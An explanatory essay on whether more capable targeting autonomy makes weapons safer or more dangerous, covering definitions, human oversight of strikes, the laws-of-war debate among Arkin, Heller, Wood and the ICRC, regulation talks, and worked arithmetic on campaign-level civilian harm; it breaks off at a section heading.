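# Does More Capable Targeting Autonomy Make Weapons Safer or More Dangerous?

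## What targeting autonomy is and what "safer" could mean

Targeting autonomy is a weapon's ability to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. It is older than artificial intelligence. A land mine has it in the crudest form, since whoever lays the mine does not know who will set it off, or when. Many warships carry close-in weapon systems, guns that can find and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and some tanks carry a smaller equivalent against rockets. Loitering munitions, which are more recent, are drones that carry a warhead and circle over an area until a target appears. Some can select the target themselves.

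Armed forces have mostly used such weapons for defence, against objects like missiles that can't be mistaken for civilians. They are now buying mobile, offensive ones that are meant for more kinds of target and rely more on AI software to recognise them. People disagree about whether better software makes these weapons less dangerous or more. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it arises because "autonomous", "capable" and "safer" each have several meanings and people switch between them.

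The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives a useful starting definition of "autonomous" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper it first published in October 2025. A weapon is autonomous if, once a person has activated it, sensor readings trigger the strike by matching a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or home in on a target someone has already picked (terminal guidance). It also excludes decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for people to decide on. Not everyone uses this definition, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one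 can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition over farmland to look for enemy tanks. The attack involves detecting, classifying and identifying a target, deciding whether to fire and, until the explosion, deciding whether to abort. A machine or a person could do most of these tasks, and in practice they usually share them.

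Detection means noticing that something in the picture may be a target. Automatic target recognition is software that detects objects in sensor data and sorts them into targets and non-targets. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on the subject, describes the usual design, in which a first stage flags whatever stands out and a classifier then discards the clutter and labels the rest. Clutter means harmless things that resemble targets, such as a hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees. The software can report a tank where there is none (a false alarm) or overlook a real one (a missed target), and adjusting it to reduce one error increases the other.

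A person can do the searching instead, or check the boxes that the software draws on a screen, but the person and the software may receive different images. In the chapter's example, the software receives 120 frames a second with 16,384 levels of brightness (14-bit), while the person gets 30 frames a second with 256 levels.

The next step is classification, in which the software identifies the object as a vehicle, then as a tank, then as a T-72. It picks from a list of categories that its developers drew up, perhaps including "other". A person can recognise something that isn't on any list, such as a burnt-out tank that a farmer is towing away for scrap.

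Engineers often use "identification" loosely to mean a finer grade of classification, such as naming a tank's model. But an attacker needs to know whose tank it is and whether it is still in the fight. Both sides in a war may own T-72s, so software can name the model correctly every time without establishing which side the tank belongs to. Misidentification means taking a civilian, a friendly force or a harmless object for a lawful enemy target. Machines can help prevent it, most obviously through identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. However, a missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. People can draw on information outside the image, such as where their own units are or what a patrol reported an hour ago.

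Then a person or the software has to commit the weapon to an attack. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs American weapons of this kind, bases its main distinction on who selected the target. An operator may select a single tank, or "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and leave the exact moment of firing to the software. If the operator instead sends the munition out to attack any T-72 it finds, the operator has chosen a class of objects and the machine selects the actual target.

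Even after that, there may be time to stop the attack, from minutes down to less than a second. If a family car pulls up beside the tank, software can break off the attack if its developers made it check for cars. The Department also requires an American system that cannot finish within the intended time and area to either break off or return to the operator for further input. A person can abort only with a working radio link, enough time, and some reason to doubt what the machine is doing. To have such a reason, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, operators need to know how the system arrives at its targets, where it tends to go wrong, and what is going on around it, and they need to be able to question its output instead of trusting it too much.

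### Who can stop the attack

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves each attack, and the weapon does not fire if that person does nothing. This is often called having a "human in the loop". The American term, "semi-autonomous", covers even "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, so long as the crew's tactics make it likely that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view. The label applies whether the person who approves the attack has studied the target for an hour or glanced at a recommendation on a screen.

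The alternative, which engineers call supervisory control, is to let the machine act while an operator monitors it and may intervene. The attack then goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so an operator who is distracted, confused or a few seconds late has in effect agreed to it.

In other cases, nobody intervenes once the weapon is active. The designers may have left out a radio link, the enemy may have jammed the link, or the strike may happen too fast for anyone to react.

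The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous both when the operator has a veto and when nobody can intervene, which helps explain why people misunderstand each other. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary by the think tank CSIS on the 2012 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, says that American policy does not require a human in the loop, despite a common belief that it does, and that the phrase never appeared in the policy. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons. Some uses are exempt from that review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against missile attack.

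These arrangements describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. The Patriot air defence system, for example, has both manual and automatic modes, and jamming can leave a supervised drone unsupervised in mid-flight. The ICRC reports that, mines aside, a person watches almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can step in. It is less clear how much that person controls. Bode and Watts argue that air defence operators have drifted from active control into passive supervision, leaving them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

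### What "more capable" means

In the simplest sense, a safer weapon is a more accurate one, one that is right more often in the conditions it was built for. Developers measure accuracy by running the software on images for which they already know the answers and counting the targets it finds and the false alarms it raises.

Breadth is the range of conditions in which that accuracy holds up. The textbook chapter lists many things that can change the result, including damage to the target, the angle and type of the sensor, the weather, the background, and whether a tank is tucked into a line of trees. It mentions dead bugs on the window in front of an infrared sensor as one detail that test planners fail to consider.

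Judging context is a separate task, because an object's appearance may not show what it means in its situation. In an example from the ICRC paper, an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while it does so, but it looks much the same the day before and the day after. Even if software recognised that model of truck every time, that would not establish whether anyone may attack it. Similarly, the movements of a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor like those of a soldier about to shoulder one.

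How much of this judgement a weapon needs depends on its target. The ICRC notes that a weapon that responds to the sound and shape of a particular enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, whereas one that targets the utility trucks enemy soldiers use may well hit civilians fleeing in similar trucks. So it makes little sense to call software capable enough without specifying its task.

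A system that is accurate only in a narrow range of conditions is brittle, meaning that it tends to fail when conditions differ from those it was designed or trained for. Suppose a company trains tank-finding software on infrared images from cold nights. A tank that has been driving shows up as a warm block on a dark field, and the software comes to rely on that pattern. On new images from other cold nights, it finds 98 out of 100 tanks and rarely raises a false alarm. Then the army flies it on an August afternoon, when the sun has heated the tin roofs of tool sheds. The roofs also show up as warm blocks of about the right size, and the software labels them tanks with the same high scores as before. The software has not malfunctioned and gives no warning, though anyone with an ordinary camera would see the mistake at once.

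The textbook chapter gives a similar case, training on night images and testing on day images, as a typical unfair test. A measured success rate predicts future performance only to the extent that future data resemble the test data, and whoever is in charge at the time has to judge whether they do. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), a report by outside advisers to the Pentagon, recommended designs that let people easily determine whether a system is working "within its envelope of competence". In the case of the sheds, people could not have determined this from the score on the screen.

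### Safer for whom, and compared with what

A weapon can be safer for civilians near the target, for friendly forces, or for the people who operate it. The Defense Science Board was referring to the last group when it listed fewer "warfighters in harm's way" as a benefit of autonomy. An operator fifty kilometres behind the front is safer because of the distance, whether or not the munition can distinguish a tank from a shed.

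The interests of these groups can conflict. If the army sets its munition to attack only when the match is very close, fewer farmers die, but more enemy tanks survive to fire on the army's infantry. If it accepts a looser match, the infantry is safer, unless some of the vehicles on the road are the army's own, in which case the result is fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. An enemy may also try to cause such mistakes. Gallego (2026), a US senator's letter on the directive, asks how the Department of Defense is guarding against manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm, and what protects civilians in countries that host American forces.

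The Department calls the failure it wants to prevent "unintended engagement", a term that covers both civilians and friendly troops. But it judges failure largely by what commanders and operators intended, so if a commander wants to kill civilians and the weapon does it efficiently, the weapon has worked as intended. Anyone worried about misuse needs a broader definition of safety.

"Safer" also requires a comparison. The loitering munition, with its small warhead, may seem safer than an artillery barrage on the edge of a village. It might do worse than a patient soldier with a good view of the road, but better than a frightened one at night. People most often leave out the comparison with no attack at all. That comparison is the right one whenever the army would have left the road alone if the munition had not been cheap and readily available. In that case, every civilian the munition kills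 is an additional death. The Department sets this comparison aside in its directive, explaining that minimising failures does not mean cutting risk to the lowest possible level "by never engaging targets".

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for the conduct of war, supplies a minimum standard for every weapon.

- **Distinction:** Attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or sick have protection too.
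- **Proportionality:** An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to make this comparison beforehand, on the basis of what is reasonably foreseeable.
- **Precautions in attack:** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets and to keep civilian harm low, including in the choice of weapon. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

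The ICRC argues that the user of an autonomous weapon has to make these assessments when activating it, for every strike that might follow. Lawyers disagree about whether better machines could satisfy the rules.

### Four positions

Some people think more capable autonomous weapons reduce harm. They argue that a machine will hit fewer of the wrong people if it recognises targets better than exhausted soldiers do and has no need to shoot first to protect itself. In their view, withholding such a weapon would therefore lead to more deaths.

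Others accept that each strike may become more accurate but still expect more capable weapons to do more harm overall. They argue that when effective weapons are quick and cheap to use, militaries will attack more often and in more places, with less time to reconsider. Better target recognition is also as useful to a government that wants to kill civilians as to one that wants to spare them.

Another group thinks weapons are most dangerous when they are partially capable. Operators watch a weapon that often fails, or don't use it, but they stop checking one that is nearly always right, and eventually it meets conditions that nobody tested. People who hold this view can also believe that a fully capable weapon would be safe, so they may disagree with the optimists only about the years before such weapons exist.

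Finally, some people think conditions of use matter more than capability. The ICRC's proposals for a treaty are close to this view. They would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and only in places without civilians. They would also limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and require that a person be able to switch the weapons off. On this view, a crude weapon used in an empty stretch of sea could be safer than a sophisticated one used in a city.

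## Whether better machines could satisfy the laws of war

The laws of war impose duties on people, not on weapons. The ICRC, which wants a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, accepts this, and Wood (2026), who defends such weapons, agrees in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. The legal question is therefore whether a commander can use a weapon that picks its own targets and still meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Optimists think this will be possible in more and more places as the machines improve. Their opponents think the rules demand judgement about particular situations, and that better recognition doesn't supply it.

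### The favourable case

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, starts from how badly soldiers often behave. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he reviews the usual explanations for war crimes, such as revenge after heavy losses, inexperience, unclear orders and contempt for the enemy, and concludes that being human is "the weakest point in the kill chain".

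Arkin's main argument is that a robot doesn't have to shoot in self-defence. A soldier who can't tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. An army can build a robot that waits, and accept losing it if the figure turns out to be armed. Arkin adds that robots feel no fear or anger, can carry better sensors than human eyes, and can combine reports from many sources faster than people can. He also thinks engineers can build robots that avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already expect. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He suggests that robots working alongside soldiers might also report crimes the soldiers commit, and that their presence might deter some.

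Most of these claims are about what engineers could build. But an army decides how long its robots wait before firing, and an army that is short of robots may set them to shoot first, as human soldiers might. Freedom from emotion also doesn't prevent every kind of fixed expectation. Software that has learned to treat warm blocks as tanks will keep doing so over a field of hot tin roofs.

Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a layer of software that allows an attack only if it breaks none of a set of coded prohibitions and a commander's orders require it. He tested a prototype only in simulation. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he wrote that such rules are hard to write because legal and ethical principles are abstract, their conditions are open to interpretation, and they often conflict. He thought battlefield use was probably a decade or two away. He would confine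 autonomous weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, and to high-intensity wars between states. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until they could meet international standards.

The lawyers on this side make an argument that depends less on future engineering. Michael Schmitt, and Kenneth Anderson with Matthew Waxman, replied to the first calls for a ban by arguing that existing law can govern autonomous weapons as it governs others. Wood points out that bombs are not all unlawful, even though a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. The law prohibits particular attacks, along with the few weapons that nobody can direct at a military target. If an anti-tank munition sometimes mistakes excavators for tanks, using it beside a building site may well be unlawful, but using it on an empty plain is not. Wood thinks even the use beside the building site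 could be lawful if destroying the tanks mattered enough and the army had no more discriminating weapon.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, says critics compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls anger. Decades of psychological research have shown that people in danger do none of this reliably. Heller concludes that it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do.

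That is a forecast, and some of his evidence comes from far outside combat. One Chinese company's software sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, and a security firm's detector recognised certain types of gun with nearly 95% certainty. A person half hidden by smoke is harder to classify than a product photograph, and a 5% error rate would produce many mistakes in a crowd with few fighters.

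Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, admit that nobody has systematically compared soldiers and machines on the tasks that the law requires. To illustrate these tasks, they describe village women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where enemy forces have attacked before. A soldier or machine would have to recognize that the women's clothes are ordinary, that they wear no insignia, that they are cutting grass and not digging trenches, and that the sickles aren't rifles. Trabucco and Heller want researchers to measure people and machines on each of these steps. Until someone does, any claim that machines would do better or worse than soldiers is conjecture.

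### A duty to use the better weapon

Some optimists go further and argue that the law could oblige a force to use an autonomous weapon. The argument runs as follows.

1. Attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and tactics, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.
2. In some attack, a force expects an autonomous weapon to harm fewer civilians than the alternatives would, while achieving the same military result.
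3. The force can feasibly use that weapon.
4. Using it would break no other rule.
5. So if the force attacks, it must use the autonomous weapon.

Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, are usually inside alongside the soldiers, and a few dozen people work in the office building next door. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the command centre, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very well and weapons fairly well. The drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that choosing the bomb would be illegal.

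The first premise has a firm basis in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also counts it as customary law, which would bind states that never joined the protocol, such as the United States.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Wood's example simply stipulates. A real commander would need to know how often this drone mistakes mops for rifles in buildings like this one. The example also offers only two weapons. If the commander could use the same drone with a person looking through its camera, the expected deaths might fall from four to one, and the same rule would then forbid the autonomous version. The ICRC argues more generally that an attacker may have to choose another weapon if it would reduce the harm by letting a person step in before the strike or letting the attacker warn civilians. In Wood's example, another precaution would be to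 wait until the secretaries have gone home.

In the third premise, "feasible" means practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations, so commanders have some discretion. Wood accepts, for example, that a force might be allowed to drop the bomb if it needed to keep the drone for another mission.

An obvious objection to the fourth premise is that the drone seems to violate distinction because it picks out the secretaries and shoots them, whereas the bomb kills them because they are near the target. Wood replies that the drone isn't an agent and so can't attack anybody. The attacker directs both weapons at the command centre, and if an inability to recognise civilians made the drone unlawful, it would count even more heavily against the bomb. This is a good reply, but it depends on the whole building being a lawful target. Wood also says that some scholars and the International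 Criminal Court hold that dropping the bomb would itself violate distinction if the attacker knows it must kill the civilians inside. He rejects this view because it would reward armies for hiding behind hostages.

The reasoning is sound if the premises hold, and critics of these weapons have sometimes accepted it. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur with grave doubts about autonomous weapons, as saying there could be an obligation to use them if they complied with the law better than people do. Arkin points out that the campaign group Human Rights Watch once made a similar case for using precision-guided munitions in cities. But the duty applies to one attack at a time, and it can favour the human-controlled weapon as easily as the autonomous one. It also covers only the choice between ways of carrying out an attack, so it doesn't address attacks that nobody would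 have made without a cheap drone.

### Surrender, intent and the weighing of lives

Opponents of autonomous weapons have several objections, and improvements in the technology affect them differently.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist whom Trabucco and Heller quote, argued that a robot's sensors might establish that something is a human being but not much else, so the robot could not identify people who are wounded or have surrendered. The philosopher Robert Sparrow adds that the signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so recognising surrender means recognising an intention. For example, according to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate.

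Heller and Wood reply that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so nobody has to guess at unexpressed intentions. There are fairly few recognised signals: soldiers put down their weapons and raise their hands, aircraft waggle their wings, and ships lower their flags. Software can learn to recognise these, and Wood cites reports that some South Korean sentry guns already recognise several. Fake surrenders may deceive a machine, as they also deceive people.

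This works well enough for a soldier standing in the open with raised hands, but not for one who is unconscious and can't express anything. The law also protects people whom the attacker should recognise as incapacitated. Wood answers that what attackers should recognise depends on what they can see, so the law expects less of a pilot than of an infantryman in the same trench as the casualty. The ICRC replies that if an army attacked people with large numbers of weapons that can't recognise the wounded, it would predictably leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis. Wood concedes part of this, accepting that such weapons need at least a minimal way of recognising the incapacitated unless the army uses them in a way that avoids the problem, such as a single strike that can't hit people it has already wounded.

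Reading intent is harder. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* argued that soldiers judge intentions partly by understanding emotions, which a machine cannot do. It gave the example of a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would recognize that the children are playing, but a machine might mistake them for armed people and their mother for someone charging at it.

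Heller first answers that legal protection depends mostly on what people do. A civilian who fires at soldiers, marks targets for an attack or carries ammunition to the front line loses it whatever the motive. In the example, he argues, if the guns are recognisably toys, a machine may notice sooner than a nervous soldier. If the mother shouts "stop playing" in a language the soldier doesn't speak, the machine may understand her better. But if the guns look real and she shouts nothing clear, Heller concedes that a human soldier would be better at seeing that this is play. He adds that the soldier may be terrified and short of sleep, and may not understand the scene in time even if capable of it.

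Sharkey also objected that the law contains no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and that battlefield common sense may be beyond any computer. These objections are now partly out of date. Developers no longer have to write such a definition by hand, and current AI models can recognize that two children with guns in a picture may be playing. Testing would have to show whether a model could do this reliably from a moving drone while an enemy tried to fool it.

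On proportionality, the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that human lives and military objectives have no fixed values for a machine to look up, and that people partly set these values when they make the judgement. Schmitt, though he favours using existing law, thought that software could estimate civilian damage with methods that armed forces already use but was unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future. Heller agrees that machines would struggle but answers that people do too. He cites Anderson, Waxman and a co-author, who reported that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can truly apply the proportionality test.

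Heller's answer addresses the claim that people weigh lives more accurately, but not Asaro's deeper point. If there is no correct answer apart from somebody's considered judgement, then there is no independent standard for comparing the machine with the soldier, and "the machine does it better" has no clear meaning. The remaining question is who has the authority to decide. Anderson and Waxman suggest avoiding the problem where possible by using autonomous weapons against submarines or incoming missiles, where few or no civilians are at risk.

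The ICRC's central argument would hold even if machines recognised targets very well, because it concerns timing. Whoever activates the weapon has to judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period of its use, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its users can't understand, predict or explain what it will do, and compares using one to "blind firing". Its examples of weapons likely to fail this test include those that use machine learning, especially if they keep learning after activation, and some swarms, whose members can behave together in ways nobody planned.

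Wood replies that predictability comes in degrees, and that a weapon needs to be predictable enough for its mission. Heller thinks making decisions in advance is an advantage, because the people who program and activate a weapon can think slowly and ask for advice, unlike a soldier under fire or an operator with seconds to veto a strike. He borrows the term "meaningful human certification" to describe people checking beforehand that the target is lawful and that the weapon can do the job at least as well as soldiers could.

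Both sides place the decisive judgement before launch, but they disagree about how much anyone can foresee then. A weapon can meet far more surprises in a day over a city than in an hour over open sea. The two sides also seem to disagree about what counts as knowing a weapon well enough to use it. If engineers have thoroughly measured an image-recognition system's errors but can't explain why it makes them, Wood's test would allow its use where the measured risk is acceptable. The ICRC asks for an explanation as well as a prediction, and if armed forces applied that strictly, it would rule out much of the image-recognition software now in use.

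### An armed man at a market

Suppose a government is fighting rebels who wear no uniform. It sends a small armed drone over a town to attack rebel fighters. At the market the drone finds a man with a rifle slung across his back, standing at a vegetable stall beside a woman and two children.

**Distinction.** The rifle is weak evidence that the man is a fighter. Wood notes that in civil wars and failed states civilians often carry the same weapons as fighters. In case of doubt the attacker must treat the man as a civilian, and Wood advises holding fire until he does something hostile, such as aiming at soldiers. The government may attack a known member of the rebel force with a continuous combat role at any time, but it would learn that from intelligence about who he is, not from the drone's picture. A drone that shoots anyone carrying a rifle would therefore be unlawful here on both Wood's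 account and the ICRC's, however well it recognises rifles.

Now the man takes the rifle off his back and points it down the street, which software can detect. He may be about to fire on a patrol, but he may also be showing the gun to a buyer or scaring off a thief. Heller is right that acts matter more than motives in law, but the act must still be part of the fighting between the two sides, and scaring off a thief isn't. In a similar example from the ICRC, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection as a civilian if he means to sell them but loses it during the theft if he is helping the enemy, and his movements may be exactly the same in both cases. Arkin's argument does apply here. The drone can wait until the man aims at soldiers or fires, because the army can accept losing it, whereas a patrol standing in front of him might not wait.

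**Proportionality.** Suppose intelligence has identified a man as a rebel, and a strike on him is expected to kill a child. If he is an ordinary rifleman, killing him brings little military advantage, and the child's death would almost certainly be excessive. If he commands the unit that is due to attack the town tonight, lawyers might disagree about whether it would be. The judgment depends partly on his rank, which isn't visible from the air.

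A more precise weapon makes the question easier. Heller argues that using a fictional palm-sized drone that kills with three grams of explosive on a military target would always be proportionate, because the expected civilian harm would be zero. That holds if the drone has identified the right man and the child doesn't move. The commander could also impose a crude restriction, such as forbidding a shot while anyone else is within ten metres of the target. The software would then not have to judge proportionality, but the weapon couldn't be used against the man while he stayed in the market.

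**Precautions.** Feasible precautions are available here. Somebody could follow the man until he walks home alone. If the drone has a working radio link, somebody could look at the picture, and it is hard to see how the commander could justify not doing so. The ICRC objects to the launch itself, because nobody knew then about this man, this stall or this family, and so nobody could have judged an attack on them. It would therefore keep such weapons out of markets altogether.

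Wood's reply about the command centre helps less in the case of the market. At the command centre, the attacker aims at a building, and the drone's mistakes inside it count as incidental harm. A market is not a military objective, so the only possible target is the man, and if the drone is wrong about him, the attack has no lawful target.

Both camps would hold fire while the rifle is on the man's back. They disagree about whether the commander may let the drone decide whether to fire once he takes the rifle off his back.

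### Which standard applies

Much of this disagreement comes from people using different standards. Suppose that in 100 attacks of some kind the average soldier shoots the wrong person 10 times, a careful soldier 5 times, an autonomous drone 6 times, and the same drone 3 times if a person checks its camera before each shot. (These figures are invented.)

All four fail by a standard of perfection. Hardly anyone defends that standard openly, but Wood accuses critics of applying it to machines in practice. The ICRC's demand that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law seems close to it, although the ICRC also speaks of foreseeable changes and predicting effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty".

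The drone meets the standard set by the average soldier. Heller says even most critics accept the test of whether machines comply with the law at least as well as people. But Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whom he quotes, describe the usual benchmark as a "competent and conscientious human soldier", and the drone narrowly fails that standard. The choice of benchmark especially matters for Arkin's argument, because he draws on atrocities, and the soldiers who commit them lower the average.

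If the standard is the best available means, the drone fails as long as a person could check its camera feed. The drone may meet the standard once the enemy jams the radio link, particularly if the only alternative is artillery. Using the same drone could therefore change from unlawful to obligatory within a day.

The reasonable commander standard applies to a person's decision rather than an error rate. Under this standard, which goes back to an American military tribunal at Nuremberg, commanders are judged by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander who has seen test results showing 6 errors in 100 must consider them. One worry is that this could reward ignorance, since a weapon with poor sensors gives its user less information and so less to answer for. Wood says that a weapon's limits don't excuse anyone, but determine where a commander may use it. The ICRC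 adds that using an autonomous weapon can't justify skipping a check that another feasible weapon would have allowed.

These last two standards have the best claim to be the law, and they are compatible, since a reasonable commander has to choose the least harmful feasible means on the information available. The average-soldier benchmark comes from the debate about banning these weapons and doesn't appear in the rule on precautions. Outperforming soldiers is therefore not enough to make a machine lawful. A machine that does worse than a careful soldier may still be lawful if no careful soldier can go where it is used.

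Another objection applies however well the machines perform. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics have admitted, at least in restricted settings, but he still finds such targeting wrong for reasons that don't depend on its consequences. According to Heller, Sparrow thinks these weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. Someone who holds this view could want a ban even if every optimistic forecast proved correct.

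### Existing and proposed rules

States that have joined the First Additional Protocol must already review the legality of each new weapon. The ICRC says they must repeat the review if machine learning changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. It doubts that reviews are enough, partly because states disagree about what the existing rules require.

It therefore proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, area, duration and number of strikes. These limits follow from its argument about timing, because a smaller area and a shorter mission leave a commander fewer possible strikes to judge in advance. A weapon that a person can't supervise and switch off would have to destroy or disable itself.

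Most of this has precedents. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their user loses control of them. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one detects and engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. States restricted anti-personnel landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, but in 1997 most of them decided that only a ban would be enough.

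Fixed limits would forbid Wood's drone from entering the command centre, even when the only alternative is a bomb that kills everyone inside. People who support the ICRC's rules have to accept some cases like that if they don't want to rely on commanders to recognise them correctly.

The United States relies mainly on its own policy, a 2023 Department of Defense directive that provides for reviews by senior officials. The directive doesn't ban weapons that target people or restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and the Department can amend it without any other country's agreement.

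In November 2026, states met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Travers (2026), writing before the meeting in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, explained that they would discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument on autonomous weapons. The talks ran over into Saturday, 21 November, and ended with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the decision settles neither the instrument's content nor its legal status. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. States could still adopt the result as a binding protocol, but Løvold points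 out that opponents could delay this at a later meeting.

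## Why fewer errors per strike can still mean more harm

A commander who picks the least harmful weapon for each of a thousand attacks has obeyed the rule on precautions every time, and the rule doesn't limit the number of attacks. Whether better targeting autonomy spares civilians overall therefore also depends on how many attacks there are.

### Harm over a whole campaign

A simple formula for expected civilian harm is

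H = N × [p × w + (1 − p) × c]

Here N is the number of attacks, p is the chance that the target is wrong, w is the average harm of a wrong attack, and c is the incidental harm of a correct one, such as the death of somebody walking past a real tank.

Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes and aims 10 of them at the wrong target. It then buys a weapon with better software, which halves the error rate to 5%. Because the weapon is cheap and commanders trust it, the army carries out 400 strikes and aims 20 at the wrong target, twice as many as before.

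To turn strikes into deaths, assume that a wrong strike kills three civilians on average and that a correct one kills 0.2, or one civilian for every five strikes. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Strikes | Error rate | Wrong strikes | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 100 | 10% | 10 | 48 |
| New software, same number of strikes | 100 | 5% | 5 | 34 |
| New software, more strikes | 400 | 5% | 20 | 136 |
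| Software that never errs | 240 | 0% | 0 | 48 |

The break-even growth in N is the old harm per strike divided by the new harm per strike:

N₂ / N₁ = [p₁w + (1 − p₁)c] / [p₂w + (1 − p₂)c]

In the example, the break-even ratio is 0.48 / 0.34, or about 1.41, so 41% more strikes cancel the benefit of halving the error rate. If correct strikes harmed nobody, the army would have to double its strikes to do so. The break-even point is lower when correct strikes also harm passers-by, because better recognition doesn't prevent that harm. Even with software that never makes errors, 2.4 times as many strikes would bring the deaths back to 48.

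Total harm can also fall. If the new munition has a smaller warhead that halves both w and c, the break-even growth rises to about 2.8. The extra strikes may also replace more harmful attacks. The army in the example kills 88 more civilians with its 400 strikes than with its 100, but if those strikes prevent the shelling of a village that would have killed 150, fewer people die in total.

A weapon can also raise N, the number of strikes, by being too weak. The military analyst Amos Fox argues this about precision weapons, and The National Interest's *Are Smart Bombs Actually Killing More Civilians?* gives a numerical example. If each precise strike kills one civilian but it takes five strikes to achieve the objective, a conventional strike that kills two civilians and works the first time causes fewer deaths.

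### When real targets are rare

The error rate p depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects a system observes, so the same software can have different error rates.

The clearest example is the use of Patriot batteries against ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to a Defense Science Board task force (2005), over 30 days the batteries engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also fired on two friendly aircraft, partly because of faulty identification equipment, killing three crew members. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

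The batteries wrongly engaged friendly aircraft on two of 41,000 sorties, or about 0.005%, but they made only eleven engagements in all, so 18% of their engagements were wrong. If there had been nine friendly sorties instead of 41,000, the same error rate per sortie would have produced about 0.0004 wrongful engagements. The batteries would have been no better at telling aircraft from missiles, but they would have had far fewer chances to make a mistake.

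The 0.005% error rate is a rough figure. About 60 Patriot units were in the field and could observe the same flight many times, so the Defense Science Board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. The error rate per observation was therefore much lower than 0.005%. This makes the problem harder for designers, because a system that is wrong about once in a million observations can still shoot down friendly aircraft.

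The same arithmetic applies to a munition looking for tanks. Suppose its software recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. Among 100 tanks and 100 other vehicles, it correctly identifies 90 tanks and mistakes one other vehicle for a tank. On roads with 10 tanks and 10,000 other vehicles, it correctly identifies 9 tanks and mistakes 100 other vehicles for tanks.

The number of strikes (N) and the share of them that hit the wrong target (p) can rise together. An army usually attacks the obvious concentrations of enemy forces first. If it keeps sending out munitions after that, they search places with fewer tanks and more tractors, and a larger share of the strikes will hit the wrong target even though the software hasn't changed.

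### Where to set the threshold

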